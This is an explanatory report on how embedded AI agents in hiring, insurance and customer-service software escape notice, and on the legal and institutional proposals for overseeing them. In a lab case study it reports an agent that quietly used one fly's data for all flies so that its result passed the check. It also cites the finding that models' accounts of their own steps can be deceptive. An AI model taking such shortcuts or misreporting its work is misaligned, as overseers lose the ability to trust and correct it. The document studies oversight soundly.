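# Can people oversee AI agents they do not know are acting on them?

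## How AI agents act on people without being noticed

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that takes several steps towards a goal and acts through other programs instead of only producing text or a score. It can look up or change a record, send an email, book a meeting or start another agent. Over the past two years, makers of office software have added agents to the systems that employers use for job applications, insurers for claims and companies for complaints. Many of these agents have no screen of their own. Applicants whose applications pass through an agent still get an email at the end, as before, and it gives little hint of how it was produced.

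An AI system's provider is the company that makes or sells it. The deployer is the employer, insurer, bank or public agency that uses the system on people. The person affected is the applicant, patient, driver or claimant the decision is about, who usually deals only with the deployer and never uses the software. An embedded agent runs inside the deployer's ordinary software, with no screen or name that the person affected would see. An agent network is a group of agents, often from different providers, that pass work and results to one another.

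### What separates an agent from a score or a chatbot

A scoring model takes in data about a person and returns a number, such as a credit score or an estimated risk of fraud. A person or another program must then act on that number. A chatbot returns text in reply to a message. An agent may also produce a score or text, but it then takes the next steps itself, such as writing the score into a file, moving the file to the next stage and sending a letter.

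Researchers who catalogue agents need a stricter test than that. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used products and set four conditions for an agent. It must do most of a task without a person's input, though a person may still make the critical decisions. It must accept a broad goal and break it into parts, which in practice meant using other programs at least three times without step-by-step instructions. It must have "write access", meaning it can change things on a computer as well as read them. And it must handle vague instructions and new tasks. The last condition excludes specialised products, so the Index's findings describe the general platforms on which institutions build their agents better than they describe a finished agent that only screens CVs.

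Suppliers draw a similar line, but less consistently. Oracle's *Human Capital Management features with AI*, a running list for its human resources (HR) software, puts the estimate of time to hire under "Predictive", the rating of job applications under "Generative" and the applicant screening template under "Agent". But it also puts an "AI Agent for Job Skills Enrichment" under "Predictive". The labels therefore don't settle what matters, which is whether the software can act.

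### How agents get into software an institution already has

Microsoft documents the customer service version in most detail. It tells administrators who want its Case Management Agent to work alone to create an account for the agent, give it the role of Customer Service Representative, and attach a shared mailbox so that emails leave from a central address. The administrator picks a level of automation for each line of business. At the "Full" setting, the agent reads the customer's email, asks for missing details, sends a solution and marks the case resolved if the customer accepts. At a lower setting, it only drafts emails, which a human representative reviews and sends. The set-up steps include no notice to the customer that software wrote the message. Microsoft's *Set up Case Management Agent for case follow-up and closure* adds that the agent can close a case by itself when a customer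 fails to answer a set number of follow-ups.

In September 2026, Microsoft announced in a notice to administrators, *Resolve customer emails autonomously with AI* (2026), that the agent could now handle incoming emails from start to finish. A human representative would get a case only if the customer was dissatisfied or the problem remained. An administrator still has to enable the feature, and the notice's statement that "no action is required" means only that it had become available.

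Usually, someone at the deployer has to switch an agent on. Microsoft separates features that an update turns on for users automatically from those that an administrator must enable. At least one agent, a Microsoft tool released in March 2026 that answers questions about a firm's own sales, is turned on automatically. Microsoft has also switched on AI summaries of customer cases for deployers that had left them off, although a summary is not an agent. SAP, a German supplier of business software, likewise marks some HR features "Automatically on" but labels its agent for preparing performance reviews "Customer configured". The suppliers' documents therefore give little support to the fear that an update alone will start an agent acting on job applicants.

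Employers mostly no longer have to make a separate purchase to get an agent. Workday, another large HR supplier, promised customers new agents "without needing additional procurement cycles", in the announcement carried by CIO and Leader, *Workday Illuminate™ Expands with New AI Agents for HR, Finance, and Industry*. Procurement is slow and unpopular, but it is often when lawyers and data protection staff get to ask what a product does to people. An agent can be turned on in a settings page without that review.

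Once an agent is turned on, it can start working without anyone asking it to. Oracle's *Candidate Selection Process* describes a 2026 update that lets an administrator tie an agent to a stage of hiring, so that it launches whenever an applicant reaches that stage and meets certain conditions. Oracle's *Redwood Experience* covers three linked agents that search for candidates and add them to a pool; one runs on a schedule, and workflow events trigger the other two. SAP advertises a connected network of agents across recruiting, payroll and performance, "working together behind the scenes". Outside suppliers' agents can also run inside Oracle's recruiting software. Eightfold AI sells one that conducts interviews, and RChilli's *Candidate Prescreening* documents one that screens candidates.

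AI agents are also entering insurance. Paneri (2026), in *The Qusar Protocol*, describes a release by Guidewire, whose software many insurers use to run claims. One of its agents takes the first phone call after a loss and turns what the caller says into a structured claim record. Another feature, on restricted release, summarises the file so that adjusters can skip the long event log. An adjuster who relies on both features is working from an AI summary of an AI transcription. In April, Guidewire's competitor Duck Creek (2026) launched its own platform for embedding agents in underwriting and claims.

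There is less evidence about public administration, and some of it suggests that some public bodies may not have these agents yet. SAP sells a "sovereign cloud" edition to customers with extra security and data requirements, which many public bodies have. SAP's spring 2026 release table listed generative AI and its assistant Joule as not yet available in that edition. Public bodies that use the ordinary commercial editions get the same agents as other customers.

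### How common they are

The best available figures come from consultancies, market analysts and the security industry, and none of them measures how many agents act on applicants or claimants. In mid-2025 the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,993 companies and found that 62% were at least experimenting with agents. Staufer and colleagues, who cite the number, warn that such estimates are prone to conflicts of interest and hype. At about the same time the analyst firm Gartner (2025) asked 360 heads of IT applications about fully autonomous agents, which need no human oversight, and only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying them. The two results are compatible because experimenting with any kind of agent is a much lower bar than considering a fully autonomous one. Gartner's (2025) much-quoted 40% figure is a forecast, made in August 2025, of the share of business applications that would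 contain task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from under 5%.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a trade body for computer security, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. It found that 13% said their agents ran fully autonomously, 53% let agents run alone on low-risk tasks but had people review riskier actions, and 24% kept a person involved in most tasks. Security Boulevard's *Managing AI Agents Is Not Just a Visibility Issue* (2026) reports a separate Alliance survey in which nearly 43% of respondents said more than half of their employees regularly used agents, while only 5% managed adoption centrally.

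Agents are common in large organisations and mostly do work that the organisation regards as low-risk. But the deployer is the one judging the risk, and copying dates out of a CV looks like clerical work to an employer.

### One job application, five agents

This example is invented, though most of its parts resemble products on sale. Joan Pereira applies for a job as a depot planner at a haulage firm. The firm uses HR software from supplier A, and last year an HR manager added two agents from supplier B that run inside it. Joan is one of 212 applicants for 20 interview slots.

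| Step | What the agent does | What Joan sees | What the recruiter sees | What the suppliers' systems hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the CV (supplier A) | Copies the CV into data fields, and enters a part-time job of 2019–2023 as ending in 2019 | A page thanking her for applying | Nothing | A holds the CV and the fields |
| Checking claims (supplier B) | Compares the fields with her public career profile, finds a four-year mismatch and gives her a low authenticity score | Nothing | Nothing | B holds the fields and the score, but never receives the CV |
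| Ranking (supplier B) | Orders all 212 applicants by fit and authenticity, with Joan 58th | Nothing | The shortlist of 20 names | B holds the full order; A receives the top 20 |
| Scheduling (supplier A) | Books the 20 into line managers' calendars, then marks the other 192 applications closed | Nothing | Nothing new | A holds the bookings and the closures |
| Writing the rejection (supplier A) | Starts when an application closes, and emails Joan from the recruitment team's shared address | A polite email about closer matches | Nothing | A holds the email |

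If the date had been right, Joan would have ranked 14th and had an interview. Supplier A's scheduler and Supplier B's agents worked correctly on the data they got. The recruiter chose among 20 good candidates and had no reason to think about Joan, who ranked 58th. It is hard to identify the step at which anybody rejected her, and laws differ on whether any of the five steps would count as an automated decision.

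The claims check is realistic. Oracle's *Job Applicant Screening Advisor Enhancement* describes an agent that analyses applicants' profiles and gives confidence scores for their authenticity, so that recruiters can catch fraudulent or AI-generated candidates. Real recruiters can sometimes see more than the one in the example. Oracle's *HCM 26B Spotlight* presents an optional tab on each applicant's profile that explains where the person does and doesn't match the job. But a recruiter has to open the profile to read it, and few will open the profile of applicant number 58.

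### Three kinds of not knowing

Joan does not know that any agent handled her application, let alone five. Applicants have long been in this position. Rana (2026), in *Digital Decisions, Tangible Consequences*, notes that rejected applicants often cannot tell whether anyone read their application, and have no record of the variables or the threshold that counted against them. Rana's example is iTutorGroup, which paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a suit by the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The agency alleged that the firm's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, more than 200 qualified people in all. The applicants could not see the rule, even though it was a single fixed rule at one firm.

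For 21 of the 30 products in their Index, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling people by default that an AI is at work. They relied on public documents and correspondence with developers, so some of the 21 may have disclosure practices that are not documented. Providers of business platforms generally leave disclosure to the deployer.

Employees can also be unaware of AI agents in their own workplace. People Managing People's *Do Your Employees Know They’re Working Alongside AI Agents?* recounts a case at Outbuild, a construction scheduling company, where an agent monitored customer accounts and booked calls for the employees who managed them. Managers knew about the agent, but the wider team did not, partly because everyone in the company called it an "automation". One employee found out when a customer mentioned a meeting the employee had never set up. Trust inside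 the team took weeks to repair. This is a single case, but the same ignorance can also let an agent's errors go uncaught. An employee who mistakes an agent's routing of a case for a manager's instruction has less reason to question it, and frontline staff are usually best placed to spot a mistake.

Institutions can also be unaware of agents running in their own systems. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey of January 2026, 82% of respondents had discovered previously unknown agents during the past year, although 68% felt confident that they could see what was running. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* defines this as discovering at least one agent or workflow that the security or IT department had not known about, so one forgotten script in a year is enough. Token Security, which sells software for finding such agents, paid for the survey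 and helped write the questions, so the 82% deserves some suspicion. The breakdown of where unknown agents turned up is more useful. Internal scripts (51%) and AI platforms (47%) were the most common places, but 40% of respondents also named bought-in online software with automation built in, which is how embedded agents arrive.

A deployer can also lack a full list of the agents it runs, even if someone on its staff knows about each one. At Joan's haulage firm, the IT administrator switched on A's three agents and the HR manager added B's two, but neither has a list of all five or a record of which agents feed which. Damle (2025), in *Are we sleepwalking into an agentic AI crisis?*, advises banks to start with such an inventory, including tools embedded in suppliers' platforms, and warns that one agent's misclassification can spread through linked systems and other agents. Sharma (2026),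 in *The AI risk that few organizations are governing*, thinks few companies could say how many agents have access to their financial systems. Sharma is a partner at EY and gives no count, but the survey is consistent with this view.

### What it would take to oversee them

Oversight of an agent means being able to notice that it is acting, understand what it did, stop it, and correct the result. With embedded agents, one person rarely has all of these abilities. Joan could correct the date in a minute if she knew about it. The recruiter could ask for her to be put back on the list, but has noticed nothing wrong. Understanding is split between companies. Staufer and colleagues point out that a platform's maker cannot foresee every use of an agent that a customer builds on it, and that the customer cannot inspect the underlying model. Even if each supplier kept complete logs, someone would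 have to combine them to find out what happened to Joan.

Agents can be hard to stop. Of the 30 products in the Index, 20 have a documented way to pause or stop the agent, and four that run autonomously have no documented way to do so. On business platforms, the only options are sometimes to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. A haulage firm with doubts about one claims-checking agent might also have to stop the agents that handle its recruitment.

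Lawmakers have mostly relied on notice, contestation and audits to give people some of these abilities. Notice means telling people that a deployer is using, or has used, an automated system on them. Contestation is any way for them to have a decision explained, reviewed, corrected or overturned. In an audit, someone outside the team that runs a system checks the system or its deployer against stated criteria. Contestation is of little use to Joan without notice, because she has no reason to contest a date she believes the firm read correctly. An audit doesn't require Joan to notice anything, but the firm must be able to tell the auditor which agents it runs.

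## Five views on who should do the overseeing

Joan does much of the overseeing herself under notice and contestation, while people she will never meet do it in an audit. Campaigners, lawyers and researchers disagree about which is better. Some would rather rely on records kept by the software, on existing laws, or on barring machines from certain decisions. Most hold more than one of these positions.

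Much of the argument in 2026 has been about the Digital Omnibus, a package of legislation that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to amend several EU laws, including the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Rijo (2026) says in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* that the package is meant to cut businesses' compliance costs. Several of the writers discussed here set out their views while attacking or defending it.

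### Tell the person affected and let them object

Joan Pereira knew when her part-time job had ended, but nobody at the haulage firm did. The people affected by a decision often know the one fact that would correct it, which is a practical reason to involve them. Kyoungsic Min offers a reason of principle in *The ADM moment*, published in November 2026. ADM stands for automated decision-making, in which a computer decides something about a person with little or no human judgement. Min is a privacy counsel and represents the IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff, in South Korea. Min wrote just before new rules on such decisions were due to start in Australia and California.

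Min expects privacy law, more than the new statutes about AI, to govern agents. AI statutes mainly apply when a system enters the market, whereas privacy law applies each time someone processes personal data, so it can cover each step an agent takes. This matters because each of the five agents at Joan's firm might have passed a check at market entry and still have contributed to her rejection. However, the EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems while they run, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes.

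Min also argues that AI statutes and privacy law involve a human for different reasons. Under an AI statute, the human is there to catch errors, and that reason weakens as AI becomes more accurate than people. Privacy law's rules on automated decisions rest on self-determination, roughly the idea that people should have a say in what others do with information about them. On that basis, Joan could object even to an agent that ranked applicants better than any recruiter. But this argument will only persuade someone who already thinks that having a say matters even when it doesn't improve the result.

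The need for notice is a main theme of *Beyond Simplification*, a critique of the Digital Omnibus by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups. EDRi calls the right to information "a structural precondition for the exercise of other rights". When a notice is late or generic, people have to guess whether they have anything to contest. EDRi also defends the right to request one's data from an organisation, which it says is often the only practical way for workers and researchers to uncover discriminatory profiling.

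A public register can give notice without a message to each person. *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work*, by the campaign group Privacy International, asks employers to keep one listing every algorithm that influences how they manage workers, including those that only advise. Each entry would explain in plain language what the algorithm is for, where its data come from, how much each input counts and what authority the human reviewers have. Privacy International wrote this for delivery and taxi platforms but thinks it would work for any employer that manages people by algorithm. A register also lets a union object on behalf of members who did not notice an algorithm was affecting them. Privacy International calls transparency a necessary step but says it is not a complete solution.

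### Make institutions carry the burden

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) say that assigning a person to oversee an agent is not enough to bring it under control. They argue that drivers delegate an action to an airbag, whereas someone who gives an agent a goal also delegates discretion, the judgement about how to reach that goal. The agent turns the goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and it can go wrong at either stage. Better agents go wrong less often, but people become complacent, which makes the remaining failures harder to notice.

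Passi and Singh divide oversight into four parts and treat one of them, intervention, as dependent on the other three: knowledge, observation and control. They find that builders concentrate on intervention, offering a pause button or a request for approval. A button is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work, and customers pay for work that gets finished without interruptions. The person with the button then takes the blame for failures that others helped cause. Passi and Singh call people in this position "moral crumple zones", an existing term.

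Their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows how hard it can be to find a mistake. The team asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly's data for all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the team at first counted it as a success. They found the shortcut only by going back over the agent's steps, which required time, access to the files and knowledge of how a biologist would do the job.

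Passi and Singh conclude that builders and deployers should share oversight. A deployer should secure access to the relevant logs and the right to an independent assessment as conditions of adopting an agent. It should also decide in advance what counts as an incident and who may halt the agent, revoke its access or order a rerun, and then give those people time and training. In high-stakes sectors, it should be ready for requirements from regulators and professional bodies.

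Mitchell and colleagues are more pessimistic about the lone reviewer. They argue that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users, and that "oversight degrades the overseer" because long use of automated systems weakens the attention and skill that supervision needs. They want deployers to rotate reviewers and train them to recognise their own fatigue. The position paper *The Human Oversight Fallacy* similarly criticises the EU's AI Act for basing its idea of human oversight on doubtful assumptions about human judgement.

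The scientists in the laboratory knew that an agent was running and had its files in front of them. Joan had neither advantage, so the case for relieving individuals of the burden of oversight seems even stronger for her. This is an inference, since Passi and Singh did not study anyone in her position. But an expert reviewer at the haulage firm could have checked the agents' method without learning when Joan left her job, unless the reviewer went back to her CV.

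### Build traces into the software

Somebody has to be able to find out what happened before anyone can tell Joan or audit the employer she applied to. A trace is a record that links a decision to each agent, input, instruction and human approval that shaped it. Joan's trace would lead from the rejection email back to the wrong date. People who favour traces want providers to build them in, so that the record exists whether or not anyone was watching.

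techUK's *Agentic AI and human rights* (2026), a guest article on the website of the British technology trade body, makes the case on behalf of the people affected. It calls for clarity about when an agent is acting, what authority it has, what data it can reach and what may follow from its actions. Customers, employees and citizens could then understand a decision and challenge it. Passi and Singh are more concerned with the people who use agents at work. They ask builders to let a user click on part of an agent's output and see the steps and reasoning behind it. In both cases the record is one part of a larger scheme of oversight.

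A program can record a step as it happens without taking up anybody's attention. Reconstructing the step later is much harder. Passi and Singh warn against asking the agent itself why it did something, because models' explanations of their own steps can be incomplete, deceptive or wrong, even when they are coherent. A reviewer therefore needs records that don't depend on the agent's account.

Records are especially useful where work passes from one program to another. One task at the laboratory was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The data sometimes moved between the programming languages Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one. If an agent overlooks the difference, every label shifts by one video frame, but the code still runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible. Joan's date passed from supplier A to supplier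 B in much the same way, as a tidy entry in the right field.

The volume of agent logs makes oversight difficult. In a test that Passi and Singh describe, researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five agents, which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, producing a log of 7,230 words. An agent network that handles insurance claims would produce far more. Passi and Singh therefore want builders to pick out the few signals that a reviewer could act on. The techUK article similarly argues that a reviewer asked for approval should see the likely effect on the person and the basis for the recommendation, because reading pages of raw logs is not oversight.

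Traces also reduce the privacy of the people they are meant to protect. A complete trace would keep more information about Joan, in more places and for longer, yet the techUK article itself calls for agents to handle as little data as possible. A trace also can't lead to a correction until someone with authority over the decision reads it.

### Keep new duties few

For years, websites in Europe have asked visitors to accept cookies. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, writes that the rule behind these requests has "trained a continent to click “accept” while learning nothing substantial". People could learn to dismiss notices about agents in the same way. If the haulage firm had to announce every agent, Joan would have received five notices, and the one about copying her CV into data fields would have looked the most harmless. But someone who has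 just lost a job or a claim has more reason to read an explanation than someone trying to get past a cookie banner to a web page.

This scepticism has some support from researchers who favour transparency. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that current rules on disclosing the data behind AI often fall short of their aims because policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. They write about data rather than notices to applicants, and they still regard the calls for transparency as crucial for accountability.

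Duties can also burden useful systems, and Barczentewicz gives the example of fraud prevention. The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, included fraud prevention in an exemption from the cookie-consent rule in its draft of May 2026. But the exemption covers only the security of "the interface", and most fraud prevention protects the service behind it. Barczentewicz quotes the lawyer Peter Craddock, who observed that under this wording fraudsters would usually have to consent before anyone could act against them. An employer that uses an agent to catch invented CVs might similarly worry about explaining to every applicant how the agent works.

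Barczentewicz's larger complaint is that the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national privacy authorities, read the cookie rule so broadly that it covered ordinary browser signals. Regulators can therefore greatly expand a modest statutory duty. Barczentewicz wanted the GDPR to apply only where the organisation holding the data could realistically identify someone, and the Council moved that test into the non-binding preamble. EDRi had opposed the test because the same data could then be personal for one company and not for another. Under that test, a supplier in an agent network that received records without names might fall outside the law entirely.

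In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) also argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the deadline for many of these systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In the United States, the supporters of Colorado's 2026 rewrite of its AI law belong to the same camp. Rijo reports that the Digital Omnibus was pitched as saving €5 billion by 2029, but that figure covers the whole package and can't be used to estimate the cost of telling an applicant about an agent.

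Opponents of new duties can also point to older laws that apply whatever technology produced the result. The claim against iTutorGroup rested on an age discrimination law decades older than the software. EDRi replies that people who receive no specific information about an automated decision may be unable to recognise a breach of discrimination or consumer protection rules, so the older laws also depend on people being notified.

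### Keep some decisions away from machines

A ban protects even people who don't know that an agent exists, which makes it attractive where agents are embedded. Some lawyers think Article 22 of the GDPR already bans significant decisions made solely by automated means. EDRi reads it as a prohibition with narrow exceptions, not merely a right that each person has to invoke. Barczentewicz, who favours a looser rule, agrees that the EU's highest court endorsed a prohibition in principle in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA.

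The effect of such a ban depends on its exceptions. One exception covers decisions that are necessary for a contract, and the Commission proposed letting a deployer rely on it even when a person could have made the same decision. EDRi calls this circular, because a company could build its service around automated decisions and then cite that design as proof that they were necessary.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, object to a narrower class of decisions on different grounds. They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future, then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. A college that admits applicants by their predicted first-year grades is doing this, but one that uses a fixed test-score threshold or a model that imitates its past admissions officers is not. Wang and colleagues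 acknowledge that prediction is appealing because human judgement is inconsistent, costly and often biased.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, picked eight systems for close study, including tools for bail, hiring, credit and life insurance, and tested each against seven objections. One objection is that events in people's lives are hard to predict by any method, and another is that developers often predict a stand-in for what they care about. For example, a tool for finding patients with high medical needs predicted their healthcare costs, which are a poor guide to need where people have unequal access to care. The researchers found evidence for all 56 combinations of system and objection, but it was often only partial or circumstantial, and for the life insurance tool it always was. They attribute the gaps to secretive developers and a lack of research.

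The objection about contestation matters most for oversight. A proper appeal requires an explanation, access to the data and someone to review the case. Developers sell their tools on the promise of saving this labour, so a tool whose decisions people could properly contest would be much less attractive to buyers. Wang and colleagues judged that none of the eight offered a satisfactory way to contest a decision.

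Wang and colleagues would therefore reverse the burden of proof, so that developers have to show why a system is not harmful before anyone uses it. Their 2023 draft calls predictive optimisation "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the published version, they instead wrote that it fails on its own terms, and they kept the burden on developers. They accept that some uses matter little, such as choosing who sees a holiday advertisement. They also think hiring needs less justification than bail, because a rejected applicant can try employers with other criteria. This reason is weaker if many employers buy the same agents.

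Where places are scarce, Wang and colleagues suggest a partial lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. If 100 of the 212 applicants had met the haulage firm's standard, each would have had a one in five chance of an interview. But if the standard included years of experience, the wrong date could have kept Joan out of the draw. The case against prediction applies to at most one of her five agents, the one that ranked applicants. The original error came from an agent that only copied text.

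### Where the views are compatible

Most of these proposals could be used together. The techUK article proposes both clear information for the people affected and mandatory human authorisation wherever an agent's decision could materially affect someone's rights, livelihood or access to services. Privacy International wants human review as well as its register, and wants companies to audit the results for bias where they cannot explain how an AI tool uses its inputs. Passi and Singh put most of the burden on organisations but would still let individual users contest an agent's work.

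Critics of regulation share some ground with the campaigners. The Commission had proposed a clearer legal basis for using personal data in AI and an unconditional right for people to object. Barczentewicz supported the proposal, called the right to object its central safeguard, and complained when the Council's draft removed both. Michael McGrath, the EU commissioner for consumer protection and justice, insisted in November 2026 that simpler rules need not mean weaker protection (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*). Few of the parties seem satisfied. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, found that industry thought the cuts to regulation were too slow, while digital rights groups thought they went too far.

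Some of the disagreement is about values, and evidence won't settle it. Suppose an agent picked better depot planners than any recruiter, and every human review made the selection slightly worse. Min would still give Joan the right to object, while someone who cared only about finding good planners would see no reason to. Notices can also undermine a ban. EDRi fears that rules allowing automation under certain conditions will make it normal, and an employer that has sent its notices and offered a review may feel it has done enough.

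The proposals also compete for staff time. An hour that a claims handler spends on objections is an hour not spent checking a random sample of the agent's decisions. Objections come from people who know about a decision and have the confidence to complain, whereas a random sample would include some people like Joan. Which is the better use of the hour depends on how well each method works, and much of the quarrel between the five camps comes down to six questions of fact:

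1. Does the duty to tell people cover an agent that only contributes to a decision? Min's argument that privacy law follows an agent from step to step helps Joan only if one of the steps before her rejection triggers the duty.
2. Are people told in practice? EDRi expects specific notices to lead to complaints and appeals. Barczentewicz's account of cookie banners suggests that most people would ignore them.
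3. Can people who find out get a decision changed? If they seldom can, self-determination is a right on paper, and Wang and colleagues have a stronger case that proper appeals cost more than deployers will pay.
4. Do staff who review an agent's work catch its mistakes? The techUK article relies on them for the most serious decisions, and Mitchell and colleagues expect them to get worse with practice.
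5. Do audits find what the people affected cannot see? Institutions can take over the burden from individuals only if an auditor would notice that a CV reader gets dates wrong.
6. Can a decision be traced through a network of agents? If the suppliers' records don't connect, Joan and the auditor will both get stuck at the last agent in the chain, and keeping machines out of some decisions will look more reasonable.

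## Does the duty to tell people cover an agent that only contributes to a decision?

That depends on where the person lives. In the EU, the UK and California, the main duty to announce an automated decision applies only when no human plays a real part in it. In Colorado, Australia and Illinois, a duty to tell people can apply even when a machine only helped. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will also require notice of some systems that only assist.

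These laws refer to "processing", "technology", a "system" or a "computer program", not to agents. A lawyer applying them to Joan Pereira's rejection must first settle whether the haulage firm used one system or five, and which of them made the decision.

| Law and start date | What triggers the notice | What it contains | When the person gets it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 (2018) | A significant decision "based solely on automated processing" | That automated decision-making exists, its logic and its likely consequences | When the organisation collects the data, or within a month if it got them elsewhere; also on request | National data protection authorities and courts |
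| UK: Articles 22A–22D of the UK GDPR (5 February 2026) | A significant decision with "no meaningful human involvement" | Information about the decision, with ways to comment, reach a human and contest it | No fixed deadline | The data protection regulator and courts |
| California: privacy regulations (1 January 2027) | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | The purpose, how the system works, and rights to opt out and get access | At or before the collection of the data | The state privacy agency and the attorney general |
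| Colorado: SB 26-189 (1 January 2027) | Technology that serves to "materially influence" a consequential decision | Beforehand, that the deployer uses it; after an adverse outcome, its role and the person's rights | Before use, and within 30 days of an adverse decision | The attorney general only |
| Australia: Privacy Principle 1.7 (10 December 2026) | A program that makes a decision, or does something "substantially and directly related" to making it | The kinds of personal information and the kinds of decision | Permanently, in the privacy policy | The Information Commissioner |
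| Illinois: Human Rights Act amendment (1 January 2026) | An employer's use of AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline and similar matters | That the employer uses AI for these purposes | Left to state rules | The Department of Human Rights; individuals can also bring claims |
| EU: AI Act, Article 50 (2 August 2026) | An AI system that interacts directly with people, unless this is obvious | That they are dealing with AI | By the first interaction | National authorities |
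| EU: AI Act, Article 26 (2 December 2027) | A high-risk system that makes decisions about people or assists in making them | That the deployer is using the system on them | No fixed deadline | National authorities |

New York City has also had a notice rule for certain hiring tools since 2023.

### Where the decision must be fully automated

Article 22 of the GDPR applies when a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment "without any human intervention" as an example, so a rejected job application can be significant enough. Most disputes are about the word "solely". The EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review", so a decision still counts as solely automated if a recruiter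 just approves every score.

Article 22 restricts automated decisions, but the duty to tell people about them comes from Articles 13 to 15. Article 13 covers data that an organisation collects from the person, Article 14 covers data it gets elsewhere, and Article 15 covers what it must disclose on request. All three require the organisation to reveal automated decision-making of the kind described in Article 22 and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". An employer has no such duty if its agent only advises a recruiter who then really weighs each application. According to the preamble, people should know when an organisation profiles them, meaning that it uses a computer to evaluate things about them. But a preamble only guides how a law is interpreted and creates no duty.

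Other parts of the same articles apply regardless of the level of automation. An organisation must tell people why it uses their data and who receives it. If it did not get the data from them, it must normally name the source. Joan should therefore learn that the firm consulted her public career profile, but not that an agent did so or that the profile counted against her. She could also ask for a copy of her data, which would show the wrong date. Rijo writes that most people discover automated decisions through such requests, but Joan has no reason to make a request.

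The UK had the same Article 22 until 5 February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. Rijo describes this as a move in the opposite direction from the EU. An organisation may now automate significant decisions if it provides safeguards, which include telling people about the decisions it has taken. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. The rules still apply only when no person is meaningfully involved, but anyone judging that involvement must now consider how far the decision came from profiling. This might help Joan slightly, because a shortlist copied from an agent's ranking looks less like a recruiter's own work.

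California's rules define human involvement more precisely. Technology "substantially replaces" human decision-making when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it together with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. The state's privacy regulator finalised the rules in July 2025, and businesses must comply with the part on automated decisions from 1 January 2027.

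In all three places, an employer can avoid the special notice by adding a competent reviewer. This is reasonable if the reviewer is as good as the law assumes. But it makes an applicant's right to know depend on how the reviewer works, which only the employer can see. Applicants get the same emails whether a recruiter reads every application or clicks "approve" 212 times without reading them.

At Joan's firm, the recruiter saw 20 of the 212 applicants' names. No person weighed the other 192 applications, so the better view is that those rejections were solely automated. A lawyer for the firm might call the process a human choice with some help from software, and that may be true for the 20 applicants the recruiter saw.

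### When a supplier's score counts as the decision

A firm in this position might reply that the ranking came from a supplier and is only information. The credit agency SCHUFA made a similar argument before the EU's highest court. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving SCHUFA's score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had produced the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the decisions.

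The court disagreed on 7 December 2023. It held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the agency's customer "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. Otherwise, nobody would have had to explain the score, because the agency could have said it decided nothing and the lender could have said it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score. Rijo notes that the ruling brought credit agencies under Article 22, which had previously seemed to concern lenders.

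The ruling means that a decision can happen earlier in a chain than the step where someone announces it, though how much earlier is uncertain. The scheduling agent closed Joan's application because supplier B's ranking had placed her outside the top 20. That ranking closely resembles SCHUFA's score, since it is a computed assessment of a person that the deployer follows almost automatically.

The authenticity score is a harder case. The ranking agent combined it with a measure of fit. In the SCHUFA case, a poor score almost always led to refusal, whereas a low authenticity score might ruin one application and move another down two places. For Joan, it made the difference between 14th and 58th place, but the SCHUFA judgment doesn't settle whether a score counts as a decision if it was decisive for one person, or only if it usually is.

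The judgment almost certainly doesn't cover the agent that read Joan's CV, because that agent only copied text and didn't assess her or predict anything about her.

The companies' legal roles also differ. SCHUFA scores people for its own business, so it is itself responsible for the data. Supplier B might handle applications only on the haulage firm's instructions, which would make it a "processor" under the GDPR. The firm would then still have the duty to inform applicants, and Joan wouldn't need the SCHUFA judgment to hold the firm responsible for the ranking. She would need the judgment if supplier B kept its own scores on people and sold them to many employers.

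If the ranking is the decision, explaining it may reveal other agents. The same court ruled in February 2025 that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. The firm could hardly do that for the ranking without mentioning authenticity scores, though it could easily leave out the CV reader.

### Colorado's test of material influence

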